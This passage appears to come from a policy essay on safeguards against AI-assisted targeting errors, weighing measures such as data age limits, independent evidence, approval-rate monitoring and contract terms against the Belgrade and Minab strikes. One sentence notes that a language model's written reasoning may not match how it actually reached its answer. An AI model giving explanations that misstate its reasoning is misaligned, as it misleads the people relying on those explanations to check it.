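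Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so it must review new means and methods of warfare. But RUSI recommends frequent software updates to balance assurance with pace, which would soon make a single legal review out of date. RUSI also finds shortages of digital skills in the organisations that design, check and run the system, which suggests that careful reviewers will be scarce.

The government may be loosening its limits on autonomous engagement at the same time. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, in February it began reviewing the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody could tell whether the new system had made strikes safer or more dangerous.

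### Compulsory vetting

The simplest US reform would be to make vetting compulsory. This would catch a file that contradicts another agency's records, but probably not a mistake that all the agencies share.

The workload is considerable. At about twenty targets a session, 1,000 targets would fill 50 sessions. Each session normally takes ten working days, so the agencies would need to run ten at once to finish in ten weeks. An overloaded agency could get through its sessions by abstaining on every target.

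A random sample would be a good compromise. If staff sent 100 randomly chosen files out of the 1,000 for full vetting, and the agencies found ten wrong targets, the commander would know that roughly 5 to 18 per cent of the whole list was probably wrong. Staff would still send doubtful files for vetting separately. The sample doesn't depend on anyone having doubts, and it would give armies an error rate they currently lack. Outsiders could read in published doctrine whether vetting was compulsory, but only officials with clearance could count the abstentions.

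### A maximum age for data

Under this rule, the software would not nominate a building unless somebody had gathered evidence of its current use within, say, the past year. If 2 per cent of sites change use each year, about 130 of 1,000 entries will be wrong after seven years, compared with 20 after one. The rule would not catch a mistake that was in the file from the start.

Taking a fresh look at each site also requires few staff in peacetime. If each look takes two hours, one analyst could check 1,000 sites in a year, provided a satellite or aircraft photographs them. The same work might be impossible in the first days of a war, which is a reason to do it earlier.

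Staff could defeat the rule by approving the old photograph again and resetting the date. The photograph's age therefore has to be counted from the day it was taken, not the day it was last reviewed. A recent picture may also show nothing about who is inside, so the limit should apply to evidence of what the building is for.

Outsiders could check this measure better than they could check most others. After a strike, anyone can buy satellite images and find out roughly when a wall or playground appeared. If it had been there for years, the military would have to explain what its staff had looked at.

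### A second check on independent evidence

A person outside the team that proposed the target would look for evidence that the proposal is wrong. This is the most useful measure against stale records and false matches.

A new drone flight over every building would cost far too much, but searching phone books, maps and business listings is much cheaper. At 15 minutes per site, searching for 1,000 sites would take 250 hours, or a week's work for just over six analysts, and software could do most of it. Staff could then save drones and informants for the sites where the search found something odd or nothing at all. In some countries these searches will find very little, and an army shouldn't treat an empty result as proof that a building is military.

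Checking one source against another is only a formality if the second got its information from the first. To rule this out, each source would need a record of where its information came from, and intelligence agencies may be reluctant to share that. Outsiders also can't repeat a search that uses secret sources, as they could a search of public listings.

### A human judgement recorded first

Having reviewers write down their own reading of the imagery before they see the software's label should catch mistakes that are visible in the picture, such as delivery vans labelled as military trucks. Holbrook's drone experiments suggest that this step doesn't help much when the reviewer has little to look at.

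Reviewing 1,000 buildings at five minutes each would take 83 hours, about a week's work for two people. The bigger difficulty is that reviewers know why they are looking. If every picture they receive shows a proposed target, it is easy to answer "possible military site" every time.

Supervisors could mix pictures of known schools and clinics into the cases that reviewers check, locked so that they could never reach a real target list. If reviewers recognised 40 of 50, the army could estimate their catch rate at roughly 80 per cent. The ministry could publish that figure without revealing any targets, although outsiders would have to trust that the planted cases were as hard as real ones.

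### Records of sources and confidence

Each entry would list the date and origin of every source, the matches the software rejected, the confidence level it assigned, and the method used to work out the location. A record does not catch errors by itself, but it allows the next reader to question the analysis and investigators to find out later who knew what.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want AI systems' reasoning to remain readable by people. Gillibrand's bill would give the accountable person access to the basis for important recommendations "to the extent technically feasible", but a supplier could use that condition to justify providing very little. A language model's written reasoning may also not match how it reached its answer, so the sources and dates behind a recommendation are more useful than the model's explanation. Just Security notes that the bills give little guidance on what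 information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision. The record should at least include what the reviewer saw on the screen.

A record of the analysis behind each target costs little to store, and software can fill in most of it, but reading it takes time. A commander with sixty targets won't read sixty long logs, so each entry should start with the oldest important source and the weakest step in the reasoning. If every entry is marked "high confidence", the label doesn't help the commander tell strong cases from weak ones. Investigators with access could verify a great deal, but the public would see only what the military released.

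### Monitoring approval rates

The software can record how often each reviewer rejects a proposal and how long each decision takes. This takes almost no effort and identifies reviewers who aren't really reviewing.

Suppose one in ten nominations is wrong. A reviewer who catches only a fifth of the errors should reject about four in every 200 nominations, and would have less than a 2 per cent chance of rejecting none. But a normal rejection rate is only weak evidence of careful review, since a reviewer who rejects at random could have the same rate.

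Units can also easily manipulate their rejection rates once they know someone is watching. A unit required to reject 5 per cent of targets will do so, probably by choosing those it least wanted to attack. Supervisors should use the rate to decide whose work to examine, without setting a quota.

Governments could publish how many proposed targets they approve and reject. The American court that authorises secret surveillance reports each year how many applications it grants and denies, without naming anyone. Figures for targets would let outsiders notice a sudden change, such as a fall in the rejection rate from 8 per cent to 1 per cent when a war begins.

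### A limit on nominations per reviewer

A cap on how many targets one person may review in a shift would reduce mistakes caused by haste and fatigue, but it wouldn't reveal that a record is out of date.

Human review of the analysis behind each target might need fewer people than one would expect. In a June court filing described by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that workflows in Maven had helped send munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Working eight hours a day over that period, 11 reviewers could have spent ten minutes on each target, and 63 could have spent an hour on each. Trained analysts are scarce and targets don't arrive evenly, but 63 is a small number for a force that can attack 2,000 targets in four days.

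An army could meet the cap by assigning untrained staff, or by leaving files open on screen while reviewers did something else. The rule would need a training standard, and supervisors would need to compare the time spent with the errors caught. Outsiders could work out the number of targets per reviewer if they knew the number of reviewers, but armies don't normally publish that figure.

### Contract terms for suppliers

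Anthropic's limits did not cover analysis, but contract terms could. A contract could require targeting software to show the age of its evidence, block undated entries, and report its error rate in tests not run by the supplier. These requirements would catch faults that affect thousands of entries at once.

A narrower clause in Gillibrand's bill would require companies that provide the most capable AI models to report tampering with their data within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. A wrong target nomination based on the government's own outdated record might not count as any of these. Adding "a nomination that proved to be civilian" to the list would fix this, although the company would often learn of the mistake only from the military.

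Better contract terms would raise prices and slow updates. They could become a formality if the supplier certified its own product, or if users could dismiss a warning with one click. The government should set them for every supplier, because a company that is alone in insisting on strict terms may lose the contract. Tender notices are often public, and campaigners learned from the one for Asgard what kind of software the army wanted. Such notices would show whether the terms existed, but not whether anyone enforced them.

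### The measures applied to Belgrade and Minab

The entries for Minab rest on what officials have told reporters.

| Measure | Would it have caught the error at Belgrade? | Would it have caught the error at Minab? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory vetting | Doubtful, because the databases shared the wrong address | Possibly, if an agency had found the analyst's note |
| Maximum age for data | Only if it also covered the no-strike list | Yes, if based on the date of the imagery |
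| Independent evidence | Yes, the phone book had the embassy's address | Yes, a new photograph or business listings |
| Human judgement first | Unlikely, since the building could pass for an office | Only with recent imagery |
| Records of sources | Probably, by showing how the officer had estimated the location | Perhaps, but staff reportedly bypassed warnings |
| Approval rates | No | Unlikely |
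| Limit per reviewer | No, reviewers had weeks | Unlikely, since the error survived slower reviews |
| Contract terms | No, the error came from a manual method | Perhaps, if the software had blocked old data |

Only independent evidence gets a clear yes in both columns. The measures that make reviewers more careful do worst, because in both cases the reviewers lacked the fact they needed. But two famous cases are a poor sample of all targeting errors, and these measures would probably do better against Lavender's lists, where officers spent seconds on each name.

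### The military objection

Officers have a serious objection to these rules, because delay can also kill people. While staff look for a second source, a rocket launcher can fire or drive away. Slower targeting may also prolong the war, and a longer war can kill more civilians than a few mistaken strikes would.

The objection is strong for some targets. Suppose a force identifies 100 vehicles as mobile launchers, but three are civilian lorries with four people in each. An extra hour of checking would save at most 12 people. If the delay let 10 launchers escape, and each killed three people before the force found it again, 30 people would die, so the check would do more harm than good.

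The result is quite different for 100 barracks, because the buildings will still be there in an hour and most of the soldiers probably will be too. If three of the buildings are really clinics with 20 people in each, the check could save 60 lives while giving up almost no military advantage. Rules on analysis should therefore be much stricter for fixed sites than for mobile targets.

Armies can also check fixed sites before a war starts. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that staff matched sites from the target library in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. More than a thousand potential targets had to be reassessed. If the library had already been accurate, staff could have worked almost as fast with far less risk. Striking the wrong targets also wastes munitions and aircraft that could have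 protected soldiers elsewhere.

The claim that a faster campaign saves lives overall is harder to answer, because nobody can observe a slower version of the same war. It may well be true in some wars. But American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran over 40 days, by Airwars' count, and it is hard to believe all of them were urgent.

An exemption for urgent targets would deal with most of the objection, but commanders would be tempted to overuse it. The military could count the exemptions and have staff complete each skipped check within two days of the strike. That would be too late for the people in the building, but it could reveal the same fault in other entries in time to take them off the list.
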